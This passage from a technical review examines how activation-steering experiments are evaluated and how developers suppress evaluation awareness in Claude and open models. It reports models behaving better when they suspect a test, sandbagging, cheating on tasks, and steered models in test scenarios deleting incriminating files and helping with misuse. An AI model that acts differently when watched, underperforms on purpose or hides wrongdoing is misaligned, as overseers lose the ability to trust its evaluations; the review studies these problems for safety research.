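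Another direction, built from the gradient of the model's preference between letters, moved the model towards the original letter about twice as much as the steering vector did at the same length, although the cosine between the two was only 0.33. More random controls would not have exposed the problem, because every comparison would still have paired each letter with the same meaning.

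## Did the concept change, or did the model get worse?

Even good control directions can't make up for a poor outcome measure. If researchers count only sycophantic answers, the count falls when a model stops deferring to users, but it can also fall when the model stops understanding the questions.

### How damage can look like a lost concept

Suppose a model answers two-option questions after a user states an opinion about the answer. On its own, the model would answer 90% of the questions correctly, but on 78% of all questions it gives the user's answer regardless of whether it is right. It then agrees with the user 80% of the time when the user is wrong and 98% when the user is right.

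After negative steering against sycophancy, agreement with wrong users falls to 65%. Three quite different changes would have this effect:

| What steering did | Agrees when user is wrong | Agrees when user is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no steering) | 80% | 98% | 59% |
| The model follows the user less often | 65% | 96% | 66% |
| The model guesses on half the questions | 65% | 74% | 54% |
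| The model contradicts the user on 19% of questions | 65% | 79% | 57% |

The values in the accuracy column are for a user who is right half the time. A study that measured only agreement with wrong users would report the same success in all three cases, including the one where steering merely made the model guess.

More generally, if damage makes a model guess on a share $d$ of the questions, a rate $r$ becomes

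$$r' = (1-d)\,r + d\,c ,$$

where $c$ is the rate that guessing would give. The rate falls if it started above $c$ and rises if it started below. Models with a higher starting rate seem to improve more, and strong enough steering brings every model to the same level.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations, and that those with higher starting rates usually improved more (a correlation of 0.75). In the best configuration for each model, the final rates were in a narrow band. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 57.0% to 25.3%. The authors think steering moved the models into a similar internal state with less deference to authority. That may be right, but a drift towards some fixed rate would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell which happened from the sycophancy rates alone.

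### What should an evaluation measure?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that evaluations of steering should use open-ended text like that in the intended use, take the model's probabilities into account, make results comparable across behaviours, and include an informative baseline such as the unsteered model.

Their examples from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model show why. A corrigibility vector made the model accept a change to its programming in a multiple-choice question, but not when they asked the same question without options. With a vector for myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), the model still wrote that it would choose the "latter", long-term option. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so sampling again could have produced the opposite answer.

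Pres and colleagues then took 50 open-ended prompts, each with one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each. The myopia vector was meant to make the myopic continuations more likely, but it made them less likely, by 0.02 to 0.03 on their rescaled measure. Because the farsighted continuations fell further, by 0.05, the difference between the two still moved in the intended direction, and the problem is visible only when they are scored separately. The test is weaker because GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama 2 might never produce such text itself.

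Later studies meet these standards to different degrees. Yang and colleagues use open-ended instructions, score 500 concepts on one scale, and compare steering with both prompting and the unsteered model, but they base their concept scores on the generated text, not on probabilities. Raj meets all four standards, though not in a single test. The main experiments use the probabilities of two answer options for seven behaviours, and a smaller one uses free text for three of them. Luo and colleagues also combine probability-based scores, free text and an unsteered baseline, but mostly for one behaviour.

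Combining separate outcomes into one score can also hide damage. Yang and colleagues compute an overall score as the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, each rated from 0 to 2. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so gibberish that contains the right words scores zero. However, an answer that gets 2 for concept and 1 for both relevance and fluency has the same overall score, 1.2, as one that gets 2 for relevance and 1 for the other two. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mostly suppressed unrelated outputs instead of stereotypical ones, and that aggregate scores hid this effect.

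### Reversing the sign

If $E_+$ is the change in the score from steering along $\hat v$, and $E_-$ is the change from steering equally strongly along $-\hat v$, researchers can split the effect into two parts:

$$\text{sign-dependent} = \frac{E_+ - E_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common} = \frac{E_+ + E_-}{2}.$$

Damage that doesn't depend on the steering sign appears only in the part of the effect common to both signs. This split doesn't fully separate damage from concept change, because damage can be worse for one sign and a score near its maximum can't rise much further.

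Raj's free-text test gives one clear example of each kind of effect. It used four models and 24 prompts per behaviour, at strengths chosen under the 3-point capability budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated each answer from 0 to 4 without being given the name of the model that wrote it or details of how Raj had steered that model.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering | Sign-dependent part | Common part |
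|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Steering moved sycophancy in the direction of its sign, but it raised hallucination by about the same amount under both signs. A general disturbance that makes a model less accurate would explain the hallucination result. Yet on 150 two-option questions about common misconceptions, the same hallucination vectors had moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and sign. A multiple-choice test would therefore not have revealed the failure. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgement.

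Testing both signs also clarifies the results of Luo and colleagues on new fact-checking claims. In Qwen3-14B, the anti-sycophancy vector raised the preference for the right answer by 0.37, and the reversed vector lowered it by 0.90. The part of the effect that flips with the sign is 0.63, and the part common to both signs is −0.27. In Gemma-3-27B, both signs lowered the preference, so someone who tested only the reversed vector would have concluded that the direction worked as intended.

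### Does the effect grow with the strength?

If steering changes the concept, the measured behavior should rise or fall steadily from strong negative to strong positive steering, perhaps levelling off at the ends. Damage to the model tends to produce a dip or a peak around zero steering instead. Researchers need to steer in both directions to tell the two apart, because in either direction alone, damage also grows with steering strength.

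*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) ran such a test on "synthetic dishonesty", which means that a model has been trained to give wrong answers, whether or not it represents the right ones internally. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and used the difference between their average activations as the direction. Adding this direction to the version trained on correct answers should have produced more wrong answers. The table gives the share of incorrect answers for three of the models, with 60 questions at each strength. At a strength of 1, the added vector has the same length as the average activation.

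| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |

In Llama, strengths of −1 and 1 both raised the rate by about 25 points, which is hard to explain if the direction represents dishonesty. A test at only −2 and 2 would have looked like a success, because the rates at those strengths differ by 25 points, about three standard errors.

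Most of the steered Llama answers that Zolfaghari inspected consisted of a few tokens repeated dozens of times. The scoring method compared each answer's embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of a text, with the embeddings of a correct and an incorrect reference answer. Gibberish also has an embedding, so the method still scored it as correct or incorrect.

Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion either way. The experiment tested no steering strengths between 0 and 1, where steering might have worked without breaking the text. The direction itself was also doubtful, because a probe separated the two versions of each model almost perfectly on the original questions but did little better than chance when the questions were reworded.

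### Cases that should move in opposite directions

The opening example suggests a more direct test: include questions on which the user is right. For each of 64 facts from a science question collection, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and measured the preference for the right answer in two ways, by scoring complete response options and by scoring possible continuations of the text.

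In all four combinations of model and measure, steering raised the score when the user was wrong. A paper about such a vector would probably report this increase. But in three of the four, steering lowered the score when the user was right. In the exception, Qwen with complete response options, accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, a loss of one question, even though the score rose.

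Luo and colleagues conclude that the three mixed results look more like general opposition to the user than better fact-checking. As a simplification, suppose the model's preference for the right answer is $t-u$ when the user is wrong and $t+u$ when the user is right, where $t$ is the pull of the facts and $u$ the pull of the user's opinion. Better fact-checking raises $t$, which raises both scores. Weaker deference lowers $u$, which raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount. The model opposes users only if $u$ drops below zero. The mixed results are therefore good evidence against better fact-checking, but weaker deference could also produce them without any opposition to the user.

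Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similar trade-off. A model answers a question, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model answers again. Lee counts how often it abandons a right answer (caving) and how often it repairs a wrong one (correction). In Qwen3-4B, steering cut caving from 6.1% to 0.0%, but it also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the caving rate and $c$ the correction rate, the objection changes accuracy by

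$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k .$$

If 66% of first answers are right, as in Lee's main experiment, this gives a gain of 0.7 points without steering and 0.5 with it. The vector made the model less likely to change its answers, but not more accurate. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect, so a study that used only that control and measured only the caving rate would have reported that the vector specifically reduced sycophancy.

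However, the steered model had to answer immediately, and reply length strongly affects the results. Without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when it could write 96 tokens and 43.2% when it could write 1,024. The user's objection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points at 96 tokens and raised it by 5.7 points at 1,024. With full replies, steering might affect caving and correction differently.

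The wording of the prompts also affects how much harm a test detects. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction that turned out to represent agreement in general. The model agreed with false claims 93% of the time under casual wording and 5% under neutral wording. Steering reduced its agreement with *correct* statements about hard facts by 3% under casual wording and 30% under neutral wording. Testing only the casual wording, which causes sycophancy, would have missed most of the harm.

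*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives an extreme example in which negative steering against sycophancy made a model avoid a plain "yes" even in response to an elementary mathematical truth. The paper calls this "forced contrarianism" but does not measure how often it happens.

### Broken answers and unreliable judges

Coherence ratings show whether steering has broken the text, but discarding the broken answers can bias the result. Suppose 50 of 100 unsteered answers show a behaviour. Steering then breaks 40 answers, 30 of them on prompts where the unsteered model showed the behaviour. Of the remaining 60, 20 show it, so its rate seems to have fallen from 50% to 33%, even though steering changed none of those 60 answers.

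Comparing steered and unsteered answers on the same 60 prompts removes this illusion, but doesn't show what steering does on the other 40. Researchers can report a range for all 100 prompts, here from 20% (if no broken answers count as showing the behaviour) to 60% (if they all do).

When Llama 3.1 left an answer unfinished, Raj dropped all three versions of the answer to that prompt. None of the dropped sets concerned sycophancy. The five answers lost to positive steering all concerned hallucination and made up more than a fifth of that model's answers in this condition. Depending on their scores, including them would have put the average over all models between 1.97 and 2.18 instead of at 2.08, so they matter little for the overall result.

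The judge can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues had three people rate 1,368 free-text answers, including all the steered and unsteered answers to the 128 prompts about science facts. The raters agreed almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers that stated the correct fact, with the lower 99% confidence bound in brackets.

| Model | User wrong | User right |
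|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 (−9.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 (+4.7) | +3.1 (−6.3) |

In the human ratings, DeepSeek passed because it corrected wrong users more often and the data ruled out a loss of 10 points or more with correct users. Qwen showed no reliable improvement. The probability-based scores gave the opposite result, with the only pass in Qwen and two failures in DeepSeek, so whether each model passed depended on the outcome measure. The human ratings deserve more weight for claims about what the models write, but DeepSeek's gain amounts to 11 facts out of 64. Nearly all answers also reached the 64-token limit, so the raters saw only the beginnings.

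An automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, did much worse than the human raters. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the rating categories, was 0.56 out of a possible 1, below the 0.80 the researchers had required. It got no answers right in at least one important category. The judge had already labelled 246,528 answers, including those generated with control directions, so the researchers treat the free-text comparison between the steering vector and its controls as descriptive only.

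### Testing unrelated abilities

Tests of unrelated abilities can reveal damage that the target score doesn't measure. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks, and none checked both coherence and performance on standard benchmarks. Five checked only the first, three checked only the second, and four checked neither.

Researchers should not use the tests to choose the steering strength. Some tests should cover abilities the researchers never tried to protect, such as mathematics in Raj's experiments, and some should require long answers, where incoherence is easier to see.

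Ablation and steering can change the results of these tests without damaging the model. The 2024 blog post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* points out that a model steered away from toxicity should predict toxic text less well. A rise in perplexity on text unrelated to the concept is a clearer warning sign.

### Restoring the removed component

After an ablation, researchers can put the concept back and see whether the behaviour returns. Goyal and Daumé credit Elazar and colleagues with using this kind of check.

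The simplest restoration test, adding back exactly what ablation removed, can't show what the direction represents. It recreates the original activation, so the behaviour has to return no matter which direction was ablated.

A more useful version restores each text's value along $\hat v$ only to the average for its group (8 or 3 in the two-dimensional example from the first section), then repeats the test with the two averages swapped. If ablation did harm only because 0 lies outside the usual range, either average should repair most of the harm. If the model uses the difference between the groups, the original averages should restore the behaviour and the swapped averages should reverse it. A confound along $\hat v$ would pass this test too, because restoring the concept's values also restores the confound.

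### Could the test have succeeded?

A negative result means little if any direction would have failed the test. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, a case where they expect a real effect and see whether the test detects it. Luo and colleagues used steering from English to French as their positive control, and it passed their full test in two models.

In Qwen3-14B, the language vector passed the test with an average effect of 12.5, while the vector against toxic language failed with an average effect of 1.12. The language vector's success doesn't show that the test would detect an effect a tenth as large. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the language vector passed with an effect of 1.23, although scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

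The synthetic-dishonesty experiment had no such control for its steering test. Zolfaghari could have told the unsteered models to answer wrongly, which would have shown whether the similarity measure detects wrong answers in fluent text. Instructions don't always work as positive controls, though. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, caving fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%.

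### Which explanations does each check rule out?

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sign | damage that is the same for both signs | a confound along the direction, such as a preference for "No" |
| Several strengths of both signs | an effect that appears only at one chosen strength | the same confound, and damage at strengths outside the tested range |
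| Cases with opposite right answers | guessing, or a general tendency to agree or disagree | another cue that differs between the two kinds of case |
| Ability tests not used for tuning | a broad loss of ability | losses in abilities that nobody tested |
| Coherence ratings that count every prompt | broken text that passes for success | fluent answers that are wrong |
| Human ratings of a sample | large errors by an automatic judge | different behaviour in longer answers or on other prompts |
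| Restoring average values, then swapping them | harm that comes only from an unusual activation | a confound that returns with the concept |
| Positive control | a test that no direction could pass | real effects too small for the test to detect |

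## What has suppressing evaluation awareness shown in practice?

Developers test their models for harmful behaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic has therefore steered several Claude models to suppress evaluation awareness during such tests, to see whether they behave worse.

### Why suppress a model's sense of being tested?

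Outside evaluators regard evaluation awareness as a serious problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised it as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

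Preventing evaluation awareness during training seems difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a small training run in which awareness rose even though, at an early stage, the team had filtered out transcripts that showed it.

Steering is an alternative, but its results depend on the accuracy of the vector. If the angle error is large, much of the awareness remains, so the model can look safer than it is. If the vector also points partly towards caution, subtracting it makes the model less careful in general, and a developer could wrongly attribute this change to reduced awareness.

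General damage can bias the result in either direction. A model that reasons less well may overlook an ethical problem, but it may also fail at misconduct that takes several competent steps.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The most detailed experimental results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model before release. Anthropic first compared the final model with an earlier training snapshot on tests of misbehaviour. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten SAE features whose activity had grown most.

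The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time, by steering against them at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

The main test used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model worked as an agent and could misbehave, for example by deleting files that showed its own wrongdoing. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions was either zero or 1–5% for most vectors, and 8–9% at most. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features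 with the same length as the tested vectors. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, highest with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial misconduct scenarios (100) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

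Anthropic takes the differences between the three sets of scenarios as a sign that the model's good behaviour doesn't come only from evaluation awareness. The financial scenarios support this most directly, because the model rarely mentioned a test there even without steering and still behaved well. Without steering, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the artificial scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

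Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Almost every vector reduced the snapshot's mentions of tests to zero, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. Another possible explanation is incomplete removal, since suppression left more awareness in the final model and so may have revealed less of what that model would do without any.

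In a second experiment, an auditing model put Sonnet 4.5 through 50 longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers had to use weaker steering here to keep the text coherent. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random SAE features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

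### Was it really the sense of being tested?

The comparison with random features has several weaknesses. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously damage the model. A strength that suits the tested vectors may not suit the controls. The four vectors from contrasting prompts also differed in length from each other and from the controls, and even vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally.

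Those four vectors are also likely to be noisy, because each came from a single pair of prompts rather than an average over several pairs.

The fairest comparison is between the ten tested SAE features and the ten random ones. If the two groups were interchangeable and four of the 20 features led to at least one misaligned action, all four would be in the tested group only 4% of the time. With three such features, the figure would be 11%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many features had an effect, and is hard to judge from the highest rate among 14 vectors.

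Anthropic also excluded transcripts that a classifier had marked as garbled, which can distort the measured rates of misaligned behavior. But exclusions can't explain why the rate rose above zero. The unsteered model behaved well in every scenario, so each misaligned transcript from the steered model was a real change in behavior.

Anthropic names two rival explanations for the change. One is that the vectors also encode ethical behaviour, so suppressing evaluation awareness suppresses that too. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features don't seem to encode it. That argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which also makes the model more likely to write the word "fraud". Many of the scenarios involve falsified records or destroyed evidence, so suppressing this feature might make the wrongdoing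 itself harder for the model to detect.

One transcript counts against this. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote that it was violating the data policy by training a system on user data marked "do not use", but it went ahead.

The other rival explanation is impaired reasoning. In one scenario, the model was told to do routine overnight work and could delete files that incriminated it. After the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did the work and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually discuss this. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every obvious action, or may have made it reason less well.

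The best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation comes from answers produced without steering, so damage from steering can't explain it. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 scenarios from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the suspected features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would misbehave. This was still true when the researchers measured the features only on the prompt. However, a feature that combines evaluation awareness with caution could also produce this result.

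### The later Claude models

Anthropic changed the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from 2026. The table compares the three experiments.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed vectors | 10 SAE features, 4 prompt contrasts | 4 prompt contrasts | 3 contrasts from automatically generated prompts |
| Controls | 10 random SAE features | contrasts on unrelated topics | contrasts on unrelated topics |
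| Strength | tuned by hand for each experiment | 0.1 times a typical activation's length | 0.1 times a typical activation's length |
| Vectors that clearly increased misaligned behaviour in audits | several | 1 | 3 |

The new controls in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 are vectors for the difference between sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". They are calculated in the same way as the tested vectors, so the calculation alone can't explain a stronger effect from a tested vector. But they don't test whether any vector related to suspicion or caution would have worked.

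Anthropic scaled the vectors from all layers together and chose roughly the largest strength that still produced almost no broken text. Pushes at successive layers can add up in the residual stream, so a strength of 0.1 may cause a total disturbance much larger than 10%.

Only one of the four vectors in Opus 4.6, the contrast between "testing" and "conversation", clearly changed the audit results. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 without steering, but stayed below that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. It mainly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

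The other three vectors, one of which was an average over many different prompts about evaluation, had much smaller effects. If all four were good estimates of one direction, they should have had similar effects. The vector that worked may get part of its effect from some other difference between its two contrasting prompts. The second prompt describes "an AI having a conversation with a user", so steering towards that prompt might make a model more accommodating to users in general.

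Results on other tests of Opus 4.6 hardly changed. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, even where the model mentioned tests substantially less often. Sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users also stayed near zero. Accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions didn't change significantly, which is some evidence against general damage. However, damage that doesn't show in short answers may appear in a long audit conversation.

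Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than it does in tests without steering. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. It would then do so in real use too, and the steered result would overstate how often it helps with misuse.

Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview using three contrasts: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. All three lowered mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though its rate stayed below those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

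The contrast for behaving differently when observed probably includes some misbehaviour. Subtracting misbehaviour should make a model behave better, but the model behaved worse. A simple mixture of awareness and misbehaviour therefore doesn't explain the result, though a mixture of awareness and caution still could.

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models, so the small effect on deception in Mythos Preview doesn't hold for every model.

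Evaluation awareness has remained common in later Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic described its rate in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model doesn't always express it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript of Mythos 5.2 and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that the tools linked this to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1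 and 32% for Opus 5.

Cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't provide one, because a judge can connect an internal state to a choice without knowing what the model would have chosen if that state had been absent. Cheema also finds the results confusingly worded and incompletely disclosed, so that even the prevalence of awareness is unclear.

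### Models trained to act differently in tests

Nobody knows how the Claude models would have acted if they had believed the scenarios were real, so researchers have no known answer to check the steered results against. They can create a case with a known answer by training a model to behave one way during tests and another in normal use. If suppression works, that model should return to its normal behaviour during a test.

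Hua and colleagues suppressed evaluation awareness in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, intervening on the activations weakened the test behaviour and made the outputs more like those in normal use. This result is a positive control, showing that suppression can reveal a hidden difference in behaviour. It doesn't show that the same method would work on a difference that developed unintentionally, which could be spread over more directions.

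*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also uses a model trained to behave differently under evaluation. The researchers split the direction separating test from normal use into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Adding a recognition vector increased test-like behaviour without a matching increase in statements about being tested. A direction computed from an ordinary contrast between test and normal use mixes the two parts, so subtracting it could directly change the model's behaviour even if the model still recognises the test.

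The same researchers tried nine ways of steering Kimi-K2.5, the most evaluation-aware open model in their survey. They copied four from Anthropic's system cards, and of these only the contrast between fiction and reality worked. Steering with this contrast also changed how harmful the model's behaviour was, the kind of combined effect Anthropic had considered unlikely in Sonnet 4.5.

Steering Kimi-K2.5 with a new vector could raise or lower its evaluation awareness, and harm fell at every strength in both directions. The researchers think the vector captures the tendency to talk about tests, not harmfulness itself. But if evaluation awareness prevented harm, lowering it should have increased harm. The reduction in both directions could also be a general effect of disturbing the model.

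### A direction that detects tests but doesn't change behaviour

A June 2026 forum study, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, tested whether steering evaluation awareness affects sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The author prompted Llama-3.1-8B to sandbag and computed a difference in means between prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as normal use. The prompts in each pair differed only by a short phrase. The author set the success criteria in advance, including an effect of at least 5 percentage points that was also larger than the effect of random directions.

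How well the direction recognised tests depended heavily on the layer. For new phrases, the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one) was 0.898 at layer 12 but only 0.635 at layer 24, no better than the controls. The layer 24 direction reached about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases, so it had apparently captured the particular phrases used to compute it.

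Steering at layer 12 had almost no effect. Between strengths of −2 and 2, accuracy fell by 1.77 points, in the predicted direction but far short of 5 points. Four of 24 random directions of the same length did at least as well (p = 0.20), so the effect wasn't clearly distinguishable from that of random steering. At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points in the wrong direction, and this effect wasn't clearly distinguishable from that of random steering either.

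The author points out that the steering may have been too weak. At the largest strengths, the KL divergence on harmless prompts was only about 0.001, a hundredth of the level at which Luo and colleagues compared their vectors. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so matching their level would take a strength of about 20. The author plans to try strengths of 3 and 4, which would raise the divergence to only 0.002 to 0.004. If text stays coherent at higher strengths, even the planned test could miss a real effect.

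Another reason not to generalise from this result is that a model whose prompt causes it to underperform may do so without any sense of being tested. Suppressing evaluation awareness could then fail even with a perfect direction.

Studies that report positive effects on sandbagging need the same controls. A commenter on another forum post, *can sae steering reveal sandbagging*, asked how much performance a random vector would recover. In reply to a related question, the author said that leaving out gibberish did change the results, but argued that this shouldn't matter because the study counted correct answers. It can matter if the result is a percentage of the remaining answers. If steering reduces the correct answers from 40 to 36 out of 100 and turns 20 others into gibberish, leaving out the gibberish raises accuracy from 40% to 45%.

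### What models say, represent and do

The evidence is strongest for verbalised awareness, where a model states that it is being tested. Suppression reduced such statements in all three Claude models with detailed results, and by more than the controls did. Steering can also increase them. Heidari and colleagues (August 2026) steered four open models towards the "evaluation" side of a direction computed from 16 prompt pairs from Hua and colleagues. A judge rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the answers showed evaluation awareness. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, and the effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B.

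These pushes were up to ten times as strong as Anthropic's, relative to the activations, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. The study also couldn't test suppression properly, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated 0 without steering, which left very little to suppress.

A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Heidari and colleagues found that their direction could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations in all six models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its correlation with whether an answer would mention a test was below 0.19 in every model, generally no better than for random directions. A low rate of such mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, and a drop in that rate is poor evidence that suppression has worked.

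The most direct measurement of unverbalised awareness after steering comes from Opus 4.6. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on transcripts of the blackmail scenario. Suppression almost eliminated statements about being tested and substantially reduced the share of transcripts with signs of unverbalised awareness, but that share remained fairly high.

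This looks like partial removal, although the measure may exaggerate how much evaluation awareness remained. The oracle examined 50 tokens per transcript, and a single description that mentioned a test was enough to flag the transcript. If the oracle had an independent 2% chance of wrongly mentioning a test at each token, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a completely unaware model. Steering also produces unusual activations, which the oracle may describe less reliably.

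If awareness remained, the near-zero rate of misaligned actions in that scenario doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would act without it. The same applies to other negative results in which the only evidence of suppression is that the model stopped mentioning tests.

The evidence about behaviour is more limited. In some Claude models, certain vectors increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, more than the controls did. This makes evaluation awareness a plausible cause of some good test results. But these results can't be used to estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use, because the vectors leave some awareness in place and may also reduce caution.

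Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that models may refuse harmful requests because they recognise a safety test, or comply because they consider the task hypothetical. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split in Qwen3-32B, which complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Suppressing both interpretations at once could leave the average compliance rate unchanged even if each had a large effect.

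Changing the prompt can also test the effect of awareness, without an estimated direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models often cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2 but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1.

This is good evidence that Fable 5.2 responds to being told about a test, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single task, chosen because the line seemed especially likely to have an effect. The line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome. Because the experiment raises awareness, it can't show what Fable 5.2 would do if it had no suspicion at all. The 34% without the line may already include runs in which the model guessed that it was being tested.

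## How can the error be reduced?

Each kind of error needs its own remedy. For example, more data reduces sampling error but does not fix confounds, damage to neighbouring concepts or overshooting.

### Better pairs of texts

The easiest way to reduce the error is often to match the two texts in each pair more closely. If their activations have a correlation of $r$ in every dimension, the noise variance of their difference is $1-r$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the noise as much as using ten times as many texts. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, it would reduce the angle error with 1,000 pairs from 36 to 13 degrees.

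Adding more pairs of the same kind soon stops helping. Braun and colleagues found that vectors stabilize after a few hundred samples, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment, five pairs were enough to prevent most of the damage. When pairs are closely matched, any unwanted difference may appear in every pair, and adding more such pairs would not average it out. In Luo and colleagues' main dataset, for example, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No".

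Averaging over differently worded templates can reduce the error caused by their wording. Suppose the concept separates the groups by $4\sigma$ and each template adds a confound of length $3\sigma$. With one template, the angle error can't fall below 37 degrees. With nine templates whose confounds are unrelated, the average confound has length $1\sigma$ and the minimum error is 14 degrees. But if half of each confound's squared length is common to all nine templates, the minimum is 29 degrees.

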